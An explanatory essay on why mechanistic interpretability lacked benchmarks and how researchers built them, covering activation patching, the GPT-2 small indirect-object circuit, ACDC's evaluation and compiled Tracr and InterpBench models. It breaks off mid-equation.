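# Benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability

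## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what is a common task?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal components and the computation they carry out. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody writes the network's program by hand, it works without anyone knowing how. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as an effort to understand a model by reverse-engineering its internal computations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

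A benchmark is a test that scores competing methods on the same problem. Speech recognition, machine translation and image recognition all made much of their progress using benchmarks. Mechanistic interpretability had no benchmarks in its first years. Most of its current benchmarks test whether a method can find the parts of a network that do a given job, or the concepts that the network's internal numbers represent.

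### Inside a transformer

The benchmarks mostly concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a simple, standard test subject. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small), each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

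Elhage and colleagues call the vector at each token position the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers say that layers "read from" and "write to" the stream. A late layer can use what a much earlier layer added, provided that nothing in between has cancelled it.

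Only attention moves information from one token position to another. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, or 144 in all. At a given position, a head computes a *query* vector and compares it with a *key* vector from every position up to that point. This produces a set of weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head then mixes the *value* vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights and writes a transformed version of the mixture into the stream. Researchers can therefore study which positions a head attends to separately from what it copies. The MLP processes one position at a time, and its units are what older papers call neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into *logits*, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

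The model's *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studies the image classifier InceptionV1, defines the field's two basic terms. A *feature* is a weighted combination of neurons, or a direction in the space of a layer's activations, that stands for something a person can understand, such as a curve at a certain angle. A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

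A single neuron sometimes represents one feature, but often it responds to several. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one connection between them is effectively 25 connections that a researcher has to disentangle. Their explanation was that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which they called *superposition*. They hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" the mixed neurons into pure features.

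The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt at that unfolding. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Take an activation vector $x$, say the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one token. An *encoder* turns it into a much longer list $f$, often with tens of thousands of entries:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are weights that the SAE learns. The list $f$ is the *sparse code*, so called because nearly all its entries are zero for any one token. A *decoder* then tries to rebuild the original vector from the few that are not:

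$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

This amounts to adding up a handful of columns of $W_{dec}$, each multiplied by its entry in $f$. The columns make up the SAE's dictionary, and every column is a candidate feature. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term grows when the reconstruction is bad, the second grows when the code uses many or large entries, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Neither term measures whether an entry represents a concept, so an SAE can reach a low training loss without its entries meaning anything in particular. A researcher decides after training whether an entry means "female first name", usually by looking at the texts that activate it.

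### Activation patching

An activation may track a concept perfectly without affecting the model's output. To test whether the model uses the activation, researchers replace it and see how the output changes. This is called *activation patching*. The standard example is a task called indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

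GPT-2 small is good at this. In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, a library that gives researchers access to a model's activations, the model assigns "Mary" a 70% probability and "John" under 5% for one such sentence. Performance is usually measured by the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the model's general tendency to predict a name. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task but reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, perhaps because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name also beats every other word.

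A patching experiment needs a second sentence to supply the replacement values. The best choice is one that differs in a single respect, and here that means swapping which of the two names does the giving:

- base sentence: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" (right answer "Mary")
- source sentence: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to" (right answer "John")

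TransformerLens reports logit differences of 3.34 and 3.20 for these two, each in favour of its own right answer. The experiment then takes three runs of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) also describes it in an account for non-experts:

1. Run the source sentence and save its activations.
2. Run the base sentence and note the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". It is +3.34.
3. Run the base sentence again, but at one chosen place, say the residual stream at the second "John" before layer 5, overwrite the activation with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual, and note the logit difference again.

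If the difference changes from +3.34 to about −3.20, the patched activation carried all the information about which name to give. If the difference does not change, that information was elsewhere, or the model had another copy of it. The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position of interest.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, did this with nearly the same pair of sentences, copying from the "John gave" run into the "Mary gave" run. In the early layers, only the position of the repeated name mattered. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moved to the last token, where the model makes its prediction, without stopping at any token in between. Nanda cautions that the sweep shows where the information is but not what the model computes with it. A network that carried the giver's name to the end of the sentence and ruled it out there could produce the same results. The experiment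 also can't detect any computation the two sentences share, such as the step that recognises that a name should come next.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and *interchange intervention*. *Interchange intervention* is a useful name for the case just described, in which the replacement comes from a second, chosen input, because researchers also patch with zeros or averages. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions about the same model. It recommends swapping tokens, partly because some alternatives seem to push the model into states that ordinary text would not produce.

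The direction of patching also affects what the experiment shows. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one shows whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into an intact run shows whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. A component can be sufficient without being necessary if another component can also do the whole job.

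### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues went beyond single patches to try to explain the whole behaviour. They used "circuit" more coarsely than Olah's group had, to mean a subset of the model's components (here attention heads) and the connections between them that carries out one task. They took replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no correct answer, instead of from the swapped pair above. They also patched only the route from one head to another, to separate a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. They worked backward from the logits, looking first for the heads that affected the output directly, then for the heads that affected those, and so on.

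The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John" and register that the name has occurred before. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where they change the queries of the *name mover heads* so that those heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the name they do attend to, "Mary", into the output. Two further classes supply the duplicate signal in another way. Of the remaining two, *negative name movers* make the right answer less likely, and *backup name movers* do little until a researcher disables the regular ones.

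The evidence for individual heads is good. When Wang and colleagues fed names through the three name movers' weights, the same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The account also made a prediction that held. If the model relies on spotting the duplicated name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it, and in such sentences GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. (The team grants that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.)

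The circuit is a well-supported but partial account of how the model does the task, and the team that found it presented it that way. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure of its *faithfulness*. But a much smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so this score doesn't show that the circuit is complete. When the team disabled all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups took over. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. They left the MLPs out of the analysis, although the model cannot do the task with all MLPs after the first layer disabled.

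### The common task

In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and judged that it relied on attractive theories and had little performance to show. Funding nearly disappeared for decades. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, the work revived because researchers found a format that answered Pierce's complaint. By the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was giving teams a shared problem, and NIST, the government's standards institute, prepared the hidden test data and scored the results.

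Liberman calls this format the common task framework, and the statistician David Donoho divides it into three ingredients. The first is a public training set of correctly labeled examples. The second is a group of enrolled competitors, who all try to use the training set to infer a rule that predicts the labels. The third is a referee, who runs each submitted rule on test data that no competitor has seen and automatically reports the score.

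The ImageNet challenge in image recognition worked this way. Its organisers published about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories and withheld the labels of the test photographs. An entry could make five guesses per photograph. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto missed on 15.3% of the test photographs, and the next best team missed on 26.2%. Many people in the field doubted neural networks, but they could accept that result without being persuaded of any theory.

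Such jumps are rare. In Liberman's experience, error rates fall by a steady percentage each year towards some floor, mostly through small improvements, and people find unplanned uses for the shared data. Donoho goes further and argues that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. He may be right, though problems that are easy to score may also be easier to solve.

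To run such a contest in interpretability, an organiser would first have to get competitors to submit the same kind of object. Category labels are easy to compare, but an explanation of how GPT-2 small completes the IOI sentence could be a list of attention heads, a list of connections between heads, a set of directions in the residual stream or a paragraph of English. A referee can't rank these against each other until everyone agrees on one format.

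The referee would also need to know the correct explanation. The correct answer to the IOI task, "Mary", can be used to check GPT-2 small's output, but not a researcher's explanation of how the model produces it. Training does not supply a correct explanation to compare against. The circuit of Wang and colleagues cannot simply serve as one, because they found gaps in it themselves. If a new method returned a 27th head, the referee could not tell whether the method had made a mistake or the original search had missed that head.

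## Why did the field go so long without shared tests?

*Zoom In* (Olah et al.) was published in March 2020. More than two years later, *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho et al., 2022) reviewed over 300 works, most of them on the inner workings of neural networks, and reported that the field still had no widely accepted benchmark. There are four plausible reasons. Nobody knew the true mechanism of a trained model, and researchers disagreed about what an explanation is. Most of the work was case studies that their authors judged by eye. Some researchers also thought a young science should explore before settling on a measure. All four contributed, but none fully explains the delay.

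### No answer key and no agreed format

Researchers didn't know the correct mechanisms inside trained models, but they could have tested their methods on a network built with a known mechanism. Olah and colleagues came close to building one in 2020. To check their account of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, they wrote replacements by hand, setting every weight according to the algorithm they thought the network had learned. The replacements behaved much like the originals. Olah and colleagues used this as evidence for their own account, but researchers could also have used a hand-written mechanism to test other people's methods. Tracr, a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, made such tests practical in 2023. Räuker and colleagues pointed to another kind of test, planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether a method helps a person find it.

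In the same essay, Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers had no consensus on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. They compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a field without a paradigm, and quoted the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as saying, "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." Räuker and colleagues blamed the lack of benchmarks partly on the variety of interpretability methods. For example, some methods explain how a network handles a single input, while others aim to explain its general behaviour.

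That disagreement is a good reason not to expect one benchmark for all of interpretability, but a shared test only requires agreement among the people who use it. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treated a circuit as a set of connections and began scoring on that basis. The wider disagreement continued, and in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) still considered it an open question whether "features" are the right way to think about a model.

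### Case studies, each with its own test

Räuker and colleagues called cherry-picking pervasive. Many papers showed a few striking successes, often in toy models, without reporting how often the method failed. Räuker and colleagues also complained that researchers treated hypotheses as conclusions. For example, a researcher might look at a picture of what excites a neuron, say that it looks like a dog, and call the neuron a dog detector.

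Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe how this can go wrong. If a neuron responds to random noise resembling television static, a method that searches for its ideal input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static. In another case, researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a text model that tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. When another team disabled the neuron, the model could still label sentiment almost as well.

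The work on circuits was checked more carefully than "judged by eye" suggests. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors detect curves. For example, they tested the detectors on artificial curves at many angles, and they rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started. Wang and colleagues defined numerical criteria for their IOI circuit and reported where it fell short of them.

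These studies lacked competition. The same team chose the behaviour, searched for the circuit and designed the test. Even with a good test, nobody could tell whether another method would have done better on the same behaviour, or whether this method would have worked on a behaviour that someone else had picked. For this reason, Räuker and colleagues wanted researchers to try their methods on randomly chosen tasks.

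### Should a young science wait?

Olah and colleagues knew that some people wanted an "interpretability benchmark" and others wanted user studies. They proposed instead that researchers study a network as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about small parts of it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Olah and colleagues also recalled that microscopes had little scientific use for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one. The drawings, which included the first picture of a cell, were a qualitative result that needed no score.

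Olah and Jermyn argue that a single number hides most of what is in the data, so it is only safe to rely on one when people already understand what it measures. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. They use the phrase "Cargo-Cult Science" for papers that define a metric and measure it very carefully without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. In one example from their own work, a change to how they trained feature dictionaries looked promising in the summary statistics, and they realized they had been misled only when they inspected the features.

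They add that a number is useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses, but in a new field, nobody may have thought of the right hypothesis yet. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics. They aren't against measurement, and they admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work.

The IOI study gives this view some support. Nobody set out to look for the negative or backup name movers it found. A contest that rewarded the highest logit difference would have encouraged entrants to leave out the negative ones, because they lower it.

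On the other side, Leavitt and Morcos argue that reliance on intuition had already produced "illusory progress". Räuker and colleagues cite ImageNet as proof of what a benchmark can do, and suspect that the lack of one was holding interpretability back. Stephen Casper, a co-author of their survey, continued the argument in a series of posts that began in February 2023 with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. He is mainly concerned about which methods the field will favour without shared tests. If each team designs its own evaluation, it can pick a measure that makes its method look good. If people judge by intuition, they will favour methods that explain simple mechanisms, because those are easy to recognise. And if papers show their best examples, the field will end up with methods that work well in the best cases but are otherwise unreliable.

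Casper also objects to the choice of tasks. A person could write a short program for most of the behaviours in circuit papers, which made the mechanism easy to guess, whereas people use neural networks for problems where they can't write the program. He still thinks exploratory work should continue, and he praises the ablation tests in the IOI study. To sample the wider field, he looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a large AI conference. He found four, and in his view none tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. That is a small sample, and the standard is his own. He also co-wrote a test of whether interpretability tools help people find trojans planted in a model.

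The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both want falsifiable claims. Mechanistic work has moved in that direction. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal and mechanistic studies appear to meet Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than other interpretability work. Their hypotheses are weakly to moderately falsifiable, although they often lack clear criteria for success. The two sides still disagree about ranking methods. An experiment can refute the claim that a certain neuron detects curves without showing which method to use on the next neuron.

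Olah's side seems right that any single score chosen in 2020 would probably have been bad. That is a weaker excuse for not using controls, which take little effort and don't require a mature theory. Researchers working on a different kind of explanation had already shown how much a simple control could reveal.

### What saliency research had already tried

A saliency method tries to show which parts of an input led to a network's decision. For a photograph the network has labelled "cat", it might produce a heat map that highlights the ears. These maps were popular, and researchers applied them even to medical images.

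Leavitt and Morcos describe a set of "sanity checks" for these methods that Julius Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. In one check, Adebayo's team replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. In another, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both cases, but many methods produced nearly the same map as before. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that does not use the network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they had anything to do with the network. The team needed only randomisation and a standard rank correlation to reach most of these conclusions.

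Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim went further in 2019 and built a test with an approximate answer key. They pasted objects, such as dogs, into photographs of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene from the same pictures. The dog's pixels should matter more to the object network, so a good saliency method should give them more weight for that network. They found that some widely used methods were more likely than others to mark features as important when the network hardly relied on them.

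This kind of answer key does not work for circuits. Yang and Kim could say which pixels ought to matter because they controlled the pictures and the labels. Controlling the training data does not determine which attention heads a network will use, since two networks can learn the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. Leavitt and Morcos endorse the rule that a saliency method should give identical results for two networks whose outputs are always identical, but a circuit method should give different results if the networks compute those outputs differently.

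The random-weights control does carry over, and Conmy and colleagues later used a version of it. But it can only expose methods that find circuits where there are none. If two methods pass but return different heads, the control doesn't help choose between them. Conmy and colleagues needed known circuits to make that choice, so they used ones that people had found by hand.

### Indirect object identification becomes the test

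Conmy and colleagues noticed that several circuit studies had followed the same routine. The researchers in those studies picked a behaviour, decided which components to consider, and then patched repeatedly to remove whatever did not matter. The patching took the most work, so Conmy and colleagues automated it in an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two components if the output of one feeds into the other. The search works backward from the output:

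1. Take one edge that leads into the current component, and replace what it carries with its value on a corrupted input. For IOI, this is a sentence with three unrelated names.
2. Compare the resulting predictions with those of the full model, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good.
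4. When every edge into the component has had its turn, move to the next component back.

With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for what is left of it so far and $H_{new}$ for $H$ without the edge, the rule is to delete the edge if

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{new}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

To test whether ACDC returned the right edges, Conmy and colleagues compared its output with five known circuits. Two came from small Tracr networks. People had found the other three by hand in language models: the IOI circuit, a "Greater-Than" circuit that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and a circuit that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. For every edge in the model, they checked whether the known circuit contained it and whether ACDC had kept it. They repeated this over many thresholds and plotted the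 share of the circuit's edges that ACDC kept against the share of other edges it kept. The area under that curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing.

Some individual runs were impressive. One Greater-Than run kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit found by hand. An IOI run took eight minutes on one GPU and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

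Conmy and colleagues also adapted two older methods for shrinking networks, so that ACDC had rivals. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components to keep by gradient descent. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by an estimate of their effect on the output. These are the areas under the curve for the edges of the IOI circuit:

| What the search tries to preserve | Replacement values | ACDC | SP | HISP |
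|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's predictions (KL divergence) | corrupted input | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | corrupted input | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Full model's predictions (KL divergence) | zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Logit difference | zeros | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC performs best with the settings in the first row, and HISP performs best with all the others. But Conmy and colleagues also ran a control on a different task, completing a phrase that had occurred earlier in the text. After they scrambled the network's weights, HISP and SP could still partly reproduce the full network's predictions, at least when the team patched with zeros. The team took this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

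IOI now had a public problem and a score, so other researchers could test their own methods on it. It became, and remains, an unofficial common task. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which proposes a new search method, describes the hand-found circuit as ground truth and reports the percentage of the circuit's nodes that each method recovers.

The ACDC evaluation lacked the hidden test data and neutral referee that Donoho's framework requires. The correct answer was public from the start, and Arthur Conmy had helped to find the IOI circuit before he worked on ACDC. His team recommended KL divergence partly because it recovered several of the hand-found circuits, so they chose the setting already knowing the correct answers. They were open about this and published the unfavourable results too. Still, the 0.869 is a best case, and a researcher studying a new behaviour with no known circuit for comparison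 would not know which of the table's results to expect.

### Why a hand-found circuit is a doubtful answer key

Conmy and colleagues partly constructed the answer key they used for IOI. Wang and colleagues had described classes of heads and how the classes interact, while ACDC returns individual edges. To convert the classes into edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in a class to every head in the classes it feeds, and added all the connections to and from the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, for a total of 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, a literal conversion would have filled more than half of the key with connections from early layers, so they compromised.

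The hand-found circuit used as the answer key may also be incomplete. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold until ACDC kept 443 edges, it found the negative name mover heads, along with several others that Wang and colleagues do not list. The score counts connections to those extra heads as errors, even if they belong in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

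The Python circuit shows that this is a practical problem. ACDC found a head missing from the original description, and the people who had found the circuit by hand later added it to improve the circuit's performance. Conmy and colleagues removed two of the original heads from the answer key because they were irrelevant to the task. The original team had also lacked the software to test their proposed edges. When Conmy and colleagues ran the 37-edge circuit by itself, its average logit difference was −1.6, against +0.48 for the full model, which means that on average it gave wrong answers higher logits than correct ones. ACDC's area under the curve on this key was 0.982, its best result on any of the three language-model tasks.

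A method can also match the answer key well and still return a circuit that works badly. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compares search methods on IOI using a list of 15 standard heads (Wang and colleagues had 26, so the key itself varies). One method found 60% of those heads, and its circuit scored 0.883 for faithfulness when everything outside it was set to zero. Another found 67%, but its circuit scored only 0.217. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports a related problem with circuits for different tasks. Complete overlap or none predicts whether one circuit can do the other's task, but moderate overlap predicts very little. The paper recommends measuring faithfulness separately and cautions that hand-found "ground truth" may be unreliable.

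Even close agreement would be hard to interpret, because ACDC automates the kind of patching that people had used to find the circuits. If patching tends to overlook some kind of component, both the person and the algorithm will overlook it, and the score will still be high. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of method and metric find different incomplete parts of the IOI circuit. The methods may be at fault, or the circuit may contain heads that don't belong together.

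The correct circuits in the two Tracr networks were known, so a faulty answer key could not explain a low score on them. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it patched with zeros, but when it patched with values from corrupted inputs, its area under the curve fell to 0.679 on one and 0.200 on the other.

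## How can a transformer be built so that its circuit is known?

Conmy and colleagues knew the correct circuits in their two Tracr networks because Tracr had converted a short program into each network's weights, without training, so anyone could look up which component performed which step. Other researchers later trained networks to implement the same kind of program, to get networks with known circuits that look more like ordinary transformers.

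### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the language in which people write these programs, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). They wanted a simple model of what transformers can compute, not a way to build test cases for interpretability.

Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per token. A program starts with two of them, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and can only combine them in ways that a transformer's parts could:

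- An *elementwise* operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. An MLP does this in a transformer.
- *Select* compares every pair of positions and marks which ones each position may read from. This corresponds to an attention pattern.
- *Aggregate* averages a variable over the marked positions. This corresponds to an attention head mixing the values it attends to.

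RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Weiss and colleagues could work out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it, but they did not try to work out its weights. They also trained ordinary transformers on the tasks their programs solved. Some learned attention patterns much like the program's, and others learned a different method. The sorting program needs two layers, but transformers with one layer sorted about equally well. They had apparently learned to count how often each token occurs, which is enough when there are few possible tokens. A RASP program for a task is therefore poor evidence of how a trained network does that task, and researchers who want a network with a known mechanism have to build the mechanism in.

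### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing step, a compiler that produces the weights. Their main example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which gives the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", counting the current token. It has three lines:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` puts a 1 wherever the token is "x" and a 0 elsewhere.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` lets each position read from itself and everything before it.
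- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros over those positions.

On the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| positions it reads from | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with `tokens` and `indices` as inputs and one node for each operation.
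2. It lists the values that each variable could take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are both finite. Here `is_x` can only be 0 or 1.
3. It translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs and select-aggregate pairs become attention heads, using a library of blocks that Lindner and colleagues designed by hand. One kind of MLP block, for example, works as a lookup table.
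4. It assigns the blocks to layers. A block has to come after everything it depends on, and attention and MLP blocks have to alternate. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the model sometimes has more layers than it needs.
5. It lays out the residual stream. Each variable gets its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others, and keeps them through the whole network.
6. It writes the weight matrices and adjusts their shapes to fit a standard transformer, though one without layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most language models.

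The compiled `frac_prevs` has a residual stream of 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input: which token this is, which position it is in, and a constant 1 that some blocks need. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and both start at zero. The model has two layers and therefore four blocks:

- The first attention block does nothing. It is there because a transformer layer begins with attention, while this program begins with an elementwise step.
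- The first MLP reads the token dimensions and writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension at both "x" positions.
- The second attention block has one head, which spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier positions and averages `is_x`. At "c" it gives a weight of 1/3 to each of "x", "a" and "c", so it writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 into the `frac_prevs` dimension.
- The second MLP does nothing.

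The model then reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension. (Attention weights can't be exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the scores behind them by 100, which makes the unwanted weights negligible.)

This gives a complete known circuit against which to check a search method's results. The tokens feed the first MLP, the MLP feeds the head in the second layer, and the head feeds the output. A method is wrong if it returns one of the idle blocks or leaves out the first MLP. What the components compute is also known, because every dimension of the residual stream has a label.

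### Squeezing the compiled model

Giving each variable its own dimensions is wasteful, and trained networks appear to use superposition instead. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing them. They placed one matrix between the residual stream and all the blocks, so that the blocks read from and wrote to a smaller stream. They froze all the other weights and trained the matrix by gradient descent to keep the final output and every layer's output close to those of the original model.

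For `frac_prevs`, the stream shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss in performance, and the model got worse only below 6. The team examined a version with 8 dimensions to see what the matrix had learned. The three quantities that the program depends on (whether the token is "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) had mostly kept their own dimensions. The dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared, since the program doesn't use them. The position dimensions overlapped, as the theory of superposition predicts for features that never occur together.

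A second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. It counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list, and then moves the number there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The original used a separate dimension for each possible place in the list. The compressed model seemed to store the place as a single number, even though the training penalised every departure from the original's layer outputs.

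This is a serious problem for a benchmark because the answer key no longer describes the compressed model exactly. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this, but also see a chance to study how networks tend to represent things.

### A minimum bar

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on a compiled model as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Compiled models will always be simpler than real ones, and a method could work only because of their tidy layout. RASP also can't express some things that language models do, such as how the name mover heads in the IOI circuit make one next word a little more likely than another.

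A method that can interpret trained transformers may not have to work on Tracr's. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that it should, but Lindner and colleagues are less sure, since a method might rely on some property that only trained models have. ACDC's results support their caution. Patching with corrupted inputs worked best on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, while patching with zeros worked best on the Tracr networks. A researcher who had chosen the patching method on Tracr models would therefore have chosen the wrong one for GPT-2 small, at least if the hand-found circuit is roughly right.

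Tracr was also hard to use because few people can write RASP. Thurnherr and Scheurer tried to get language models to write it. Given five attempts at each program, GPT-4-turbo got 57 out of 101 right, mostly the easy ones, although it could solve 96% of the same tasks in Python. The researchers wrote the missing programs by hand and published 121 programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. They recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its weights look so unlike those of trained models.

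### Training a transformer to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, consider this difference a threat to any evaluation that uses Tracr models. Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and none of its features are in superposition. Compression does not solve this, because a component that was all zeros stays all zeros. They therefore trained a new transformer by gradient descent, as for any other model, while forcing it to use the compiled model's circuit.

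They adapted a method called interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, had developed to build known causal structure into neural networks. It turns the interchange intervention from a measurement into a training signal. The researcher first assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network. Training then repeats the following steps:

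1. Pick a base input, a source input and a variable.
2. Run the program on the base input, but give the variable the value it would have on the source input. Note the result.
3. Run the network on the base input, but give the assigned component the activation it would have on the source input.
4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the program's result.

With $P$ for the program, $N$ for the network, $V$ for the variable and $\Pi(V)$ for the component assigned to it, training minimises

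$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(P, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

where $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output after the interchange, $b$ is the base input and $s$ is the source input.

Geiger and colleagues show why correct outputs are not enough with a tiny network that computes "A and B". True counts as 1 and false as 0, and the network has two internal numbers:

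$$h_1 = 0.45A + 0.05B \qquad h_2 = 0.05A + 0.5B$$

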